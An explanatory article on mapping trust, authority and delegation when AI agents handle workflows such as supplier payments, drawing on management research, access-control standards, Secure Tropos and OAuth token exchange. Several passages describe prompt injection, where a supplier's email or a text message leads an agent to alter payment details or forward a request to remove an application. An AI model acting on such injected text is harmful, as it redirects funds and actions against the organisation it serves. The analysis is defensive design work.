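# How organisations map who is trusted once AI agents mediate internal workflows

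## How organisations recorded trust before AI agents

A trust map records the people, software and data involved in a piece of work, and who depends on whom for what. Few organisations keep one under that name, but most sizeable firms keep parts of one, such as an organisation chart, a list of how much spending each person may approve, and a set of computer permissions. The subject has become urgent because companies now let AI agents read their mail, fill in their forms, change their systems and brief their managers. An AI agent is a system that runs on a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT), chooses its own steps and acts through tools such as mail, databases and payment systems. When an agent takes over part of a job, people start to depend on different parties, often without anyone recording the change.

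Paying a supplier involves such dependences even without AI agents. The supplier sends an invoice, a clerk enters it into the payment system, and a manager approves it. The treasury department, which controls the company's bank accounts, then releases the money.

A *principal* is the person or body on whose behalf someone acts. Here the company is the principal of the clerk, the manager and the treasury staff. Lawyers call anyone who acts for a principal an agent, including the clerk, but in discussions of AI the word nearly always means the software. *Authority* is the right to act in the principal's name, within limits. The clerk, unlike the manager, can't commit the company to pay. *Delegation* passes on limited authority while the record still shows who gave it and who uses it, as when a finance director lets the manager approve invoices up to a set sum. *Accountability* is the duty of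 an identifiable person or body to explain an action and bear its consequences.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, states in its handbook for federal managers, *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), that senior managers can assign work and authority to people below them but remain responsible for both. The same rule applies when an outside firm runs a process under contract, so management is still accountable for whether the controls work.

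### Trust as accepted vulnerability

The treasury pays suppliers without calling them to confirm each payment. It relies on the manager to have read the invoice, and the manager relies on the clerk to have typed the right bank account. Each of these is a *trust relationship*, in which one party depends on another without fully checking them and can come to harm if they act wrongly.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives a standard account in management research of why people rely on others. It defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable" to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something important to them, whether or not they can monitor or control that party. Being willing to take a risk is separate from taking it, so a manager may trust a clerk for years before anything important depends on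 her. When something does, in this model, he relies on her if his trust outweighs the risk he sees. The outcome then changes his opinion of her for next time.

That opinion has three components. *Ability* is skill at a particular kind of task, and it does not carry over to other kinds. A firm may trust a technical expert with analysis but still keep him away from an important customer. *Benevolence* is the extent to which the trusted party wants to do good to the person who trusts them, apart from any profit in it. The article gives the example of a mentor who helps a junior colleague for no reward. *Integrity* is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Someone can have some of these and lack the rest, as when a clerk is honest and fond of her manager but still mistypes account numbers. Mayer and colleagues therefore advise anyone who asks "Do you trust them?" to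 add "trust them to do what?"

Mayer and colleagues also distinguished trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but nobody trusts him with bad news. People will cooperate with a colleague they distrust if someone powerful would punish cheating. Much of the cooperation in a finance department is probably of this kind. A clerk who enters honest invoices may be honest, or she may know that the manager will check. The controls make it less necessary to find out which, but also harder. Mayer and colleagues suggest that a strong control system can hold back the growth of trust, because people attribute good behaviour to the controls.

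The model covers one person's trust in one other person, in one direction, and the article offers propositions for others to test, not results. The model also requires the trusting person to see the risk, but a trust map has to include dependences that nobody has noticed, which may well be the ones most worth finding. A treasury assistant who has never wondered who types in the bank details still depends on that person, and the company loses just as much money if the details are wrong.

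### What it makes sense to ask of software

Mayer and colleagues meant their definition for a party whom others see as acting "with volition", which would seem to exclude a payment system. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people rely on machines, nevertheless found that the three components could be adapted to machines. Ability becomes performance, meaning what the machine does and how reliably. Integrity becomes process, meaning whether its way of working suits the situation and makes sense to the operator. Benevolence becomes purpose, meaning why the designers built it and whether people are using it for that.

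Purpose is the part of trust between people that translates least well to automation. Lee and See acknowledge that automation has only the intentions its designers built into it, and they regard loyalty and goodwill as the most central part of trust between people. They describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some participants believed they were handing control to another operator, and others knew it was going to an automatic controller. The same controller ran the pump in both cases. Participants' sense of how others saw them affected whether they delegated to the supposed colleague, but not whether they delegated to the machine. One explanation is that people share the final responsibility with a human partner but keep all of it when the partner is a machine.

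The philosopher Mark Ryan takes a stricter view of trust in AI (*In AI We Trust*, 2020). He accepts that people can have confidence in an AI system, judge it competent and be vulnerable to it, but argues that this is only reliance. In his view, trust also requires the trusted party to have either goodwill towards the person who trusts it or a commitment to doing what it ought to do, and AI has neither. Another philosopher, Mark Coeckelbergh, had argued that people can extend a "quasi trust" to machines that appear to them as social partners, but Ryan replies that such trust is misplaced. For a company, the definition of trust probably matters less than Ryan's practical worry that calling software trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

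People do ask all three questions about software. The survey in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), a study of an AI assistant inside an online platform, included the statements "This AI assistant has my best interests in mind" and "This AI assistant is honest", along with others about its expertise. Answers to such items are evidence of what users believe about an assistant, but a firm should not treat them as evidence that those beliefs are correct.

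A firm can most sensibly judge software on ability, by testing it one task at a time. It can also judge integrity in a limited sense, by checking whether a program consistently follows the rules its owner set. It should look for benevolence in the people who supply the software, set it up and answer for it. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) similarly makes trust in AI conditional on the integrity of those who design, deploy and govern it.

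### The five records

Organisations recorded whom they trusted with what long before they used AI agents. Finance departments commonly keep five kinds of record, and GAO's standards touch on all five.

The *organisation chart* sets out positions and reporting lines. It shows who gives orders to whom and who should be told when something goes wrong. GAO calls for reporting lines at every level, both vertical and horizontal, so that each unit gets the information it needs. The chart is a coarse record, though, because being someone's manager does not in itself give a person the authority to spend money.

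The power to commit an organisation comes from its *approval schedule*, which lists who may commit it to what, and up to what sum. Under GAO's rule, only people acting within their authority may authorise and execute transactions, and management may require several levels of approval for riskier ones.

The payment system enforces the schedule through *access roles*, which are bundles of permissions that an administrator attaches to a person's account. GAO treats these roles as one way of telling people what they may authorise, alongside a signature, and expects managers to review the permissions regularly. Permissions should follow the rule of *least privilege*, which gives each party only the access its task needs, but in practice adherence weakens over time. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 article by two identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST),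 mentions "entitlements creep", the slow build-up of permissions that nobody takes away, as one reason overly broad access remains a problem even with modern systems.

Some roles are dangerous only when one person holds them together. For example, anyone who can both enter and approve an invoice can try to pay a supplier that does not exist. Firms therefore keep a table of duties that nobody may combine. This follows the rule of *separation of duties*, under which no party can complete a sensitive transaction alone. GAO splits the work into authorising a transaction, processing and recording it, reviewing it, and handling the assets.

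Charts, schedules, roles and tables set out beforehand what people may do. The *audit log* records what they did by listing which account took which action, and when. Its value depends on the link between the account and the person. NIST argues that accountability requires checking both the identity and the permissions of whoever attempts a transaction, and that shared passwords defeat it. If two clerks use one account, the log shows the same name whichever of them acted.

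For the supplier payment, with made-up sums and times, the entries might look like this:

| Record | Entry for the supplier payment |
|---|---|
| Organisation chart | The clerk reports to the accounts manager. The treasury reports separately to the finance director. |
| Approval schedule | The accounts manager may approve invoices up to €20,000. Above that, the finance director must approve as well. |
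| Access roles | Clerk: enter invoices. Manager: approve invoices. Treasury: release payments. |
| Duties that nobody may combine | Entering and approving an invoice. Approving an invoice and releasing the payment. Changing a supplier's bank details and releasing the payment. |
| Audit log | Clerk's account entered the invoice on Monday at 10.04. Manager's account approved it on Tuesday at 16.31. Treasury account released the money on Thursday at 9.15. |

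This table shows a lot about who is permitted to do what, but little about who relies on whom. The manager might approve this clerk's invoices without opening them because she has never got one wrong in six years, and the treasury might look closely only when the manager is on holiday. Colleagues tend to know such things but seldom write them down. Knowledge that only a few people hold can be lost when they leave, which is partly why GAO asks managers to document the who, what, when, where and why of their controls.

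The records also rest on the assumption that the parties are people. GAO calls for "persons acting within the scope of their authority" to carry out transactions and for duties to be divided "among different people". Its examples of how to hold staff accountable are performance appraisals and disciplinary action, neither of which can hold a program accountable.

### From automation to agents

Payment software nevertheless fitted into these records for decades without much trouble. Lee and See define automation broadly as technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, and a payment system can do all of these. A typical program compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note, and passes it only if all three agree. Other people can read the rule, and the program applies it the same way every time. GAO considers automated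 controls generally more reliable than manual ones because they are less open to human error. The program needs no entry on the organisation chart, since it does only what the people who wrote and approved the rule decided in advance.

Nobody fully decides an agent's steps in advance. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe the usual design in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper. The system takes in instructions, uses them to fetch further material from other sources, processes the results, may take some action, and returns a response. It can go back for more tools and material several times before it finishes. Booth and colleagues warn that an agent with broad instructions may try several routes to its goal and use tools or data that nobody expected. This makes an access role hard to write. A clerk who enters invoices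 needs permission to enter invoices, but nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need to take. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked industry how to set least privilege for such an agent.

An agent also reads free text. The matching program takes in an amount, a supplier number and a date but ignores the covering letter. An agent can read the letter, the contract and the complaint from the warehouse, which is much of the reason for using one. It may also mistake something in the letter for an instruction, a failure that security specialists call *prompt injection*. An outsider with no account and no place on the organisation chart can therefore affect what happens inside the company. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) compares agents with traditional software in programming work. Trust in traditional software may depend on the compilers, code libraries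 and other tools behind it, while trust in an agent may also depend on the model, the prompts, the tools the agent calls and any other agents in the chain.

An agent also writes text that people act on. While the matching program returns a pass or a stop, an agent can explain, in the tone of a competent colleague, why the invoice is in order. Lee and See noted two decades ago that people may attribute intentions and motives to automation as it takes on human characteristics such as speech, so a reader may well credit the agent with honesty and good intentions that no one can check. If the manager approves a payment based on the agent's summary, without opening the invoice, the audit log will contain the same line as before, showing that the manager's account approved it on Tuesday at 16.31.

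## Drawing the map of who depends on whom

If the manager approves a payment because an agent's summary looks right, the company depends on the agent, on whoever wrote its instructions and on whoever wrote the mail it read. None of the five records has a place for these dependencies. A trust map does, but there seems to be no standard notation for drawing one that includes AI agents. The five kinds of link below combine parts of several methods, mostly from access control and requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system must do before anyone builds it.

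The easiest starting point is one process and one thing that could go wrong in it, such as a supplier payment going to a false account. The first step is to list the parties. The list gives people by both role and name, because the person in a role may not behave as the role description says. It also includes the agents, the tools they use (a mailbox, a payment form) and the data they read. It is easy to forget the model supplier, which trains the language model and usually runs it, and whoever edits the agent's instructions, a standing text that the model reads before each task. Someone who changes one sentence of that text can change what the agent does without changing anyone's permissions.

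The second step is to draw arrows between the parties:

- *May act on* runs from a party to a system or record that it has permission to read or change.
- *Acts for* runs from a party to its principal.
- *Relies on the output of* runs from a party that uses a result without fully checking it to the party that produced it.
- *Can influence through text* runs from whoever writes something to the person or agent that reads it.
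- *Answers for* runs from a person or body to a party for whose actions it is accountable.

Each arrow needs a note of its purpose, for the same reason that Mayer and colleagues wanted people to ask "trust them to do what?" An "acts for" arrow needs two facts, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes as identity (who acts for whom) and delegation (how much authority passes). A digital token can carry both.

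The kinds of dependence matter because they take different work to remove. An administrator can cancel a permission in a minute, but a manager who is used to reading summaries instead of invoices will keep doing so.

### Ownership, trust and delegation

*Modeling Security Requirements Through Ownership, Permission and Delegation* (Giorgini, Massacci and colleagues, 2005) describes Secure Tropos, a method that is probably the closest ancestor of such a map. It models a whole organisation, not only its computers, through three relations. *Ownership* gives someone full authority over a task or a piece of data. *Delegation* formally passes on a permission or a job. *Trust* is one party's belief that another will behave as it should, with or without a formal agreement.

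Giorgini and colleagues use a university as their running example. Bob, a student, owns his academic record, and Sam manages the student computer system. Bob permits Sam to release information from the record as long as Sam doesn't reveal Bob's identity. Alice, an administrative officer, gives Sam the job of getting her data on student performance. Bob wants Sam to do at most what he allowed, while Alice wants Sam to do at least what she asked. Giorgini and colleagues call Bob's act delegation of permission and Alice's act delegation of execution, and they divide trust in the same way.

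This distinction is useful for AI agents. If an agent has completed ten thousand invoices, the company has good evidence that it can do the job, but much less evidence that it uses the mailbox only for that job.

Organisations often have to delegate to parties they don't trust, such as a new outside contractor. Secure Tropos allows this if someone trustworthy monitors the contractor. If the contractor passes part of the work to a subcontractor, the monitor must watch the subcontractor too. A program translates the diagram into logical rules and traces each chain of delegation, so if A delegates to B and B delegates to C, it records a chain from A to C. It reports any chain with even one step that neither trust nor monitoring covers, because that step leaves the owner exposed. The program can also find permissions that nobody needs. In one example, two officials each pass on to the faculty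 secretariat permission to use Bob's data, but the secretariat needs it from only one of them.

One of the rules is questionable for a trust map. If A trusts B with a task and B trusts C with it, the program extends A's trust to C. But the treasury may trust the manager because it believes he reads the invoices himself. If he starts to rely on an agent, the treasury's trust shouldn't pass to the agent automatically, especially if nobody has told the treasury. It is safer to draw each step and ask whether the people later in the workflow know about it.

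Massacci, Mylopoulos and Zannone, in *An Ontology for Secure Socio-Technical Systems*, set out SI*, the drawing language that goes with the method. Its actors can be people, software or organisations, which suits a workflow that includes AI agents. They warn that designers who leave trust out of their models either skip a safeguard because they assume trust that doesn't exist, or pay for expensive protection against a party everyone already trusts.

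SI* also has a *supervision* relation, the source of the "answers for" arrow. A role that supervises another is responsible for its behaviour and can control and evaluate its work. In the SI* example, a bank director who can't deliver every service himself appoints managers and clerks, and is personally liable if the services don't comply with the bank's policies. With an AI agent, different people may hold responsibility and control. The accounts manager may answer for the agent's invoices while only the IT department can change its instructions, so the map should show both facts. SI* and Secure Tropos have had some practical use. *Security requirements engineering* (Massacci, Mylopoulos and Zannone, 2010) revised both in light of several industry case studies.

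### What an access graph leaves out

If the company's access system already stores the "may act on" arrows as a graph, nobody has to draw them by hand. NIST's *Comparison of ABAC Standards for Data Services* describes a standard that works this way, Next Generation Access Control (NGAC). In attribute-based access control (ABAC), permissions depend on attributes such as a person's role or department.

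NGAC has four kinds of relation. An assignment places a user or a file in a group. An association gives one group certain rights over another. A prohibition makes an exception to those rights, and an obligation changes them when some event occurs. Suppose the clerk is in the Accounts group, this month's invoices are in the Invoices group, and an association lets Accounts write to Invoices. The clerk can then write to each of this month's invoices without anyone having listed her permissions one by one.

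In NGAC, a program can start at a clerk and find everything she may change, or start at an invoice and find everyone who may change it. NIST contrasts this with XACML, a standard that expresses permissions as logical conditions. Finding out who can do what in XACML requires testing every possible request, and the work may grow exponentially with the size of the policy. Booth and colleagues consider NGAC suitable for AI agents, partly because its policies can change in response to events.

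*Overlaying Governance* (2026) offers a good test for any single permission, which is to ask why this agent may perform this action on this resource on behalf of this user. A full answer covers who may act for whom, in what circumstances, and how the user's permissions are passed to the agent. If nobody at the company can give that answer, the agent probably shouldn't have the permission.

Permissions alone don't show where information can go. In an example adapted from NIST, Ann may read file 1 and write to file 2, while Ben may read only file 2. Ben can still learn what is in file 1 if Ann copies it into file 2, or if a program running with her permissions does so without her knowledge. An agent that reads many sources and writes summaries does this kind of copying routinely. Booth and colleagues ask how a company can tell whether someone is entitled to see an answer that an agent has assembled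 from several sources, but they leave the question open.

The gap also exists in the other direction. A supplier has no permission to touch the payment form, but the agent reads the supplier's mail and writes to the form. NGAC can stop some flows of this kind with an obligation, such as a rule that a running program can no longer write to anything less secret once it has read a top-secret file. A similar rule that blocked the payment agent from writing to the form once it had read outside mail would be very safe, but it would stop the agent from doing its job.

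A trust map therefore needs a separate arrow for influence through text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) keeps two graphs, one of delegated authority and one of where content came from and where it can flow. The agent's tools appear in both, since a mailbox is both something the agent has permission to use and a source of unvetted text. Before an agent acts, the system has to check the first graph to see whether the agent has the authority, and the second to see whether the text behind the action is allowed to invoke that authority. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a single permission graph, in which an arrow means that one source has permission to access or influence another. That is convenient for checking an agent's conduct against policy, but a trust map also has to include influence that nobody permitted.

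### Reliance through a chain of agents

Access graphs don't show reliance either. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* sorts reliance by who is relying. In *developer–agent* trust, a programmer relies on an agent. In *agent–agent* trust, an agent uses another agent's output, possibly without a person seeing it first. In *organisation–system* trust, a team or company relies on what agents do or produce, and has to think about governance and long-term effects. One workflow can include all three. Outside programming, whoever works with the agent takes the developer's place, such as a manager who reads its summaries.

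The paper works through a software project in which several agents plan, design, write and test a program. It lists eight ways that one party relies on another, but its diagram leaves one out because it shows only direct handovers. In the missing case, the developer approves a design that one agent has drafted, and a coding agent then builds on it. The developer never rereads the design but still relies on the design agent through the code. A map of the supplier payment would have the same gap if it showed only handovers. A treasury assistant may never see the agent's summary, but she relies on it whenever the manager does.

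How much an organisation relies on an agent's output also depends on what people do with it. If a developer reads a code change before accepting it, she will probably catch a change that doesn't work. If an agent puts the same change into use without review, a subtle fault may go unnoticed until the program fails. It therefore helps to note next to each reliance arrow whether anyone checks the output, and how. This distinction is conceptual, and *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* leaves it to later studies to test how well it matches developers' own judgements of trust.

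### The supplier payment with an agent

Suppose that the company gives the clerk's routine work to an agent. The agent reads the supplier's mail, fills in the invoice form and writes a short summary, which the manager reads before he approves. The clerk handles only the invoices that the agent sets aside. An analyst in the IT department edits the agent's instructions, and an outside company supplies the model. The main arrows look like this:

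| Kind of link | People only | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| May act on | Clerk → invoice form. Manager → approval. Treasury → release of payment. | Agent → mailbox, supplier file, invoice form. Analyst → agent's instructions. Manager and treasury as before. |
| Acts for | Clerk, manager and treasury → company. | The same, plus agent → company. |
| Relies on the output of | Manager → clerk. Treasury → manager. | Manager → agent. Agent → model supplier. Treasury → manager, and through him → agent. |
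| Can influence through text | Supplier → clerk. | Supplier → agent. Analyst → agent. Agent → manager. |
| Answers for | Accounts manager → clerk. Finance director → treasury. | The same. Nobody → agent, until the company names someone. |

An organisation can find out who could cause a payment to a false account by starting at the payment and working backwards. It lists everyone who may act on the payment, then everyone whose output those people rely on, then everyone who can influence any of them through text. It repeats this until no new names turn up.

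Without the agent, the treasury relies on the manager, the manager on the clerk, and the clerk on the supplier's letter. The clerk can enter a wrong account number, by accident or on purpose, and the payment goes out if the manager doesn't compare the form with the invoice. Someone posing as the supplier can also send an invoice with a false number on it. The clerk then copies the number correctly, the form matches the invoice, and only checking the bank details on file or phoning the supplier will expose the fraud. The administrator who assigns access roles could also let one account both enter and approve invoices.

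With the agent, the administrator's path stays the same and the clerk's path matters less, because she now handles few invoices. That is an improvement, and the agent can also compare every account number with the one on file, which a busy clerk may not do. But the map now has three new paths to the false account, all through the agent.

The supplier's text is the most exposed of these, because anyone who knows the address can attempt a prompt injection by email. A false letter used to have to convince the clerk, and the manager could still look at the letter himself. Now a single email can affect both the number on the form and the summary the manager uses to check the form. Agreement between the two proves little, because both come from the agent's reading of the same email.

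Another path starts with the analyst who edits the agent's instructions. Suppose the instructions tell the agent to set aside any invoice whose account number differs from the one on file. Suppliers complain about the delays, so the analyst deletes that line, with no intent to defraud. The table of duties that no one person may combine doesn't cover the change, because the analyst has no role in the payment system. Invoices with unfamiliar account numbers then go straight to the manager with a tidy summary.

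The model supplier can change the agent's behaviour without changing anything inside the company. A new version of the model may read a smudged digit differently, or pass over a mismatch that the old version reported. Sabotage by the supplier seems unlikely, and an unnoticed change is the more realistic worry. The company already depended on the maker of its payment software, but a model, unlike that software, has no readable rules to check.

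The map also shows where the company could block these paths. All three reach the treasury through the manager's approval, so the manager needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent. Ordinary software could compare the account number on the form with the one on file and show him the result next to the summary. This works only if the agent can't change the supplier file. If the agent may update the file whenever a supplier writes that it has changed banks, a single message can alter both the invoice entry and the record used to check it. Separation of duties addresses the further question of how many parties must fail together before the company loses money.

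### Keeping the map accurate and readable

A map like this starts to go out of date as soon as someone finishes it. People give the agent new tools, the analyst rewrites the instructions, and the agent may take a route that nobody drew. One remedy is to have software record the arrows as the work happens. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a graph of users, agents, tools and databases that grows with every call. In its example, a user asks a messaging agent to read a new text message, so the graph starts with two parties and one arrow. The message contains a request to remove an application, and when the messaging agent forwards this to a settings agent, the graph gains a third party and a second arrow. A company could regularly compare such a recording with its map. The recording covers only routes that agents have taken, so the company still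 needs the map for routes they could take but haven't yet.

Permissions can also expire by themselves. For high-stakes work, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends giving an agent access only when it needs it and only for the length of the task, with continuous checks and automatic cancellation. But cancelling one permission may not be enough when several departments share an agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a scheme, VERA, in which access to a shared agent continues as long as at least one independent line of authorisation remains valid. Anyone who removes an arrow from the map should therefore check whether another line of authorisation still allows the same access.

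Reliance has no set end date, so the best a company can do is probably to date each arrow, name someone to maintain it, and review the map whenever the agent gets a new tool, model or set of instructions.

Informal reliance is harder to map because access tools don't record it. *Detecting Conflicts between Functional and Security Requirements with Secure Tropos* (Massacci and Zannone, 2006) examines a fraud by John Rusnak, a currency trader who hid losses of about $700 million at Allfirst, a subsidiary of Allied Irish Bank. Officially, the offices that controlled the traders had to get exchange rates from an independent source, and the back office had to confirm every trade with the other bank. But Allfirst didn't want to pay nearly $10,000 per office for separate rate feeds, so the offices took their rates from Rusnak's computer, where he manipulated them. He also persuaded back-office staff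 to accept his own confirmations of some trades with Asian banks instead of checking with the banks, arguing that no cash had changed hands and that they would have to check in the middle of the night.

Massacci and Zannone drew one map of roles, based on the bank's policies, and one of individuals, based on what people had done. On the map of roles, the offices distrust currency traders as a source of rates and confirmations, but on the map of individuals, the same offices trust Rusnak, a currency trader, for both. A program can detect this contradiction. The method missed another flaw. The office that measured risk used tentative trades, which Rusnak could invent, instead of trades the back office had confirmed. This gap was in the bank's own design, so it created no contradiction between the maps.

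The study was also done after investigators had worked out how Rusnak did it. It is therefore weak evidence that an analyst would have found such a failure in time, though it is good evidence that the notation can express one. Allfirst's analysts had noticed that traders could manipulate the rates but didn't warn the managers of the middle and back offices. After the fraud, the bank paid for separate feeds. Massacci and Zannone suggest a possibly cheaper fix, a code attached to the data that would have let each office detect tampering.

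A company with AI agents can draw the same two kinds of map. It can draw the official one from its records, but it has to ask people about the other. Asking "What did you look at before you approved your last ten payments?" will probably reveal more than asking "Do you follow the procedure?" If the system logs which documents people open, the company can use the log to partly confirm their answers.

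*Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* proposes that each piece of an agent's work carry a short record of which agent produced it, what evidence supports it and what remains unchecked. The manager's summary might then include a note that the agent had not compared the account number with the one on file. But the agent would also write that note, so the manager would still rely on the agent's output.

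A map that includes all this may be too crowded to read. *"Shifting Access Control Left" using Asset and Goal Models* (2025) observes that diagrams in the tradition of Secure Tropos are visually complex, which can discourage people from adopting them. It helps to keep the full record in a table, where each arrow is a row with two parties, a kind, a purpose and a date. Software can then draw only the part that answers one question, such as who could redirect a supplier payment. Some arrows will always be missing, so it makes sense to begin with the few outcomes that would do the most harm and give each its own page. The page for the false account needs about a dozen parties, few enough for a finance director to check in one sitting.

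## Whose authority an agent carries

The map of the supplier payment shows an arrow from the agent to the invoice form, but not which account the agent uses to fill it in. The company could give the agent the clerk's password, an account that several programs share, or an account of its own. The agent would enter the same invoices in each case, but the choice matters later, when an auditor asks who entered an invoice or someone needs to stop the agent quickly.

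### Four ways to give an agent access

Many programs run under a *service account*, which belongs to no particular person. Connecting an agent this way is quick if an existing account has the right permissions. But according to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, when three agents share a service account, all their actions look the same in the log. An administrator can close the account, but that also cuts off every other program that uses it.

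With *impersonation*, the agent acts under a person's own account. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard for passing on access rights, describes the impersonator as "indistinguishable" from the person within the rights it receives. The log therefore shows only the person. A company can limit impersonation to certain rights, a short period or a single use. But if the agent has the person's password, someone has to know this and change the password to stop the agent.

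Impersonation can also do harm while the work is under way. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a telemedicine site with basic credentials. The site treats the agent as having all of a doctor's abilities and opens the full patient record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can only read text, so it diagnoses the patient without the video and adds a standard note that it did not use all the information. The doctor overlooks the note. If the site had identified the agent as text-only, it could have asked for a person to watch the video.

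With *delegation*, the agent signs in as itself and presents evidence that the clerk has given it part of her authority. The log records both the agent and the clerk. The clerk can withdraw that authority, and an administrator can disable the agent.

An agent can also have *its own identity with a named owner*. It has its own account and permissions, and a register lists the employee responsible for it. This suits work that isn't done for a particular person, such as sorting incoming invoices. The owner or an administrator can stop the agent without affecting anyone else's access. But if several employees give the agent tasks, no one can tell from the log who asked for what, and the register doesn't help if the owner has left the company.

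| Form of access | What the log shows | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | The account, but not which agent used it | The account's administrator, who also cuts off every other program on it |
| Impersonation | The clerk only | The clerk or an administrator, if they know about the agent |
| Delegation | The agent and the clerk | The clerk for her own work, an administrator for the agent as a whole |
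| Own identity with a named owner | The agent and, through the register, its owner | The owner or an administrator |

Delegation is probably the best choice when an agent works for a particular employee, but the agent still needs its own identity. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking an agent's authority against the same organisational record used for human delegates, including limits on each transaction and on the total. In the supplier payment example, this would mean giving the agent its own line in the approval schedule.

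### A logic for acting on someone's behalf

The theory behind these distinctions predates AI agents. In *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (1993), Abadi, Burrows and colleagues studied what happens when a person works at one computer and needs a file from another. The file server receives the request from the person's computer and must decide how far to trust that computer's claim to act for the person. The calculus writes "A says s" when party A makes a request s, and gives the server a list of parties whose requests should be granted. Here A can stand for the clerk, a second party B for the agent, and s for the request to enter an invoice.

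*Speaks for* is the strongest relation, written B ⇒ A:

If B ⇒ A, then whenever B says s, A says s.

The server treats every request from the agent as the clerk's own, so the agent effectively impersonates the clerk. Abadi and colleagues use the same arrow, meaning "speaks for", to relate each member of a group to the group. A shared service account behaves like such a group, since each program speaks for the account and the server can't tell the programs apart.

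*Quoting*, written B|A, is much weaker:

(B|A) says s = B says (A says s)

Here the agent reports that the clerk wants the invoice entered but offers no proof. The server may still grant the request if it trusts the agent to report the clerk's wishes accurately.

*For* adds the proof:

B for A = (B ∧ D)|A

The sign ∧ means that two parties make the same statement. D is an imaginary official who certifies delegations. The request counts as coming from "B for A" when the agent reports that the clerk wants the invoice entered and D backs the report because the clerk has made the agent her delegate. In practice, a certificate signed by the clerk takes the place of D.

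"For" lets the server make a separate decision about the combination of agent and clerk. A company could let the clerk change a supplier's bank details but refuse the same request from the agent acting for her. The combination can also have more rights than the person. In an example from Abadi and colleagues, a user may run certain files but not read them, and the server lets a trusted machine acting for the user read them on the expectation that it will only run them. They conclude that the meaning of delegation is "a matter of policy or convention". A company therefore can't assume that an agent should have whatever rights its user has.

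The calculus also shows how evidence of the clerk's delegation can be lost when an agent passes work to a sub-agent, C. In C for (B for A), the sub-agent acts for an agent that has shown it acts for the clerk. In (C for B) for A, the sub-agent need not have checked that the clerk delegated anything to the agent, or even that the clerk exists. The first expression implies the second, but not the other way round. The calculus leaves out time, so it can't express a delegation that expires at noon.

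### The confused deputy

An agent with valid permissions can still do harm by using them for someone who isn't entitled to them. The classic case comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy called it a "nearly true story" because he had changed some details. It happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file for its debugging notes. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to collect usage statistics, so it gave the compiler permission to write in the directory that held the statistics file.

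The same directory held Tymshare's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write the debugging notes. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found a problem with each. The compiler couldn't block every file outside the customer's directory, because customers had good reasons to use other directories. It couldn't block everything in Tymshare's directory either, since some people had legitimate access to files there. Blocking only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Code that had been correct when programmers wrote it became wrong when someone gave the compiler an extra permission.

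According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from both the customer and Tymshare but could not indicate which it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to favour *capabilities*, which both identify a file and grant the right to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer without access to the billing records would have no capability for those records.

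The payment agent becomes a confused deputy if a supplier's letter leads it to change bank details that the letter's writer has no right to change. Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* cites Hardy's confused deputy problem as a reason to limit permissions in high-stakes work. An employee can also cause the problem unintentionally. If an agent with a broad service account answers questions for the whole finance department, a finance assistant who asks about staff costs may get figures from salary files that she can't open herself. A system that checked her rights as well as the agent's would withhold those figures.

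Capabilities would probably help an agent less than they would have helped the compiler. Programmers could fix in advance which capability the compiler used for statistics and which for debugging notes. An agent chooses its own steps, so it could still use a legitimate permission for the wrong request. The company can limit the damage by giving the agent access to one invoice at a time. A misleading letter then can't affect other suppliers, though a false account number on that invoice would still get through.

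### A token that names the agent

In today's systems, the evidence of delegation is often a *token*, a piece of data that a program presents with its request and that the issuer has usually signed. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, lets a person give one service limited access to an account at another. For example, an online calendar can read someone's itinerary from an airline. The extension by Jones and colleagues lets a program exchange one token for another that suits the next system in line. For the supplier payment, it would work like this:

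1. The clerk logs in, and the company's authorisation server, which issues tokens, gives her one that identifies her.
2. The agent sends the server the clerk's token as the *subject token* and its own as the *actor token*. It also states which system it wants to use and which permissions it needs.
3. The server checks both tokens against the company's policy and issues a new one.

With invented names, the new token might contain this:

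```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "payment-system",
  "sub": "clerk",
  "scope": "invoice:read invoice:enter",
  "exp": 1796638500,
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
}
```

The "iss" field gives the issuer and "aud" the system that should accept the token. The "sub" field identifies the clerk, and "scope" lists what the token permits. The "exp" field gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10.15 UTC on Monday 7 December 2026. The "act" field identifies the agent. If the payment system logs both "sub" and "act", an auditor can see that the agent entered the invoice on the clerk's behalf.

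The actor token is optional. If the agent sends only the clerk's token, the result can only be impersonation, and the new token identifies only the clerk. If the agent sends both tokens, the server's settings determine whether the new token identifies both the clerk and the agent. Whether a company uses delegation or impersonation may therefore depend on a server setting that nobody in the finance department has seen.

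### When the agent passes work on

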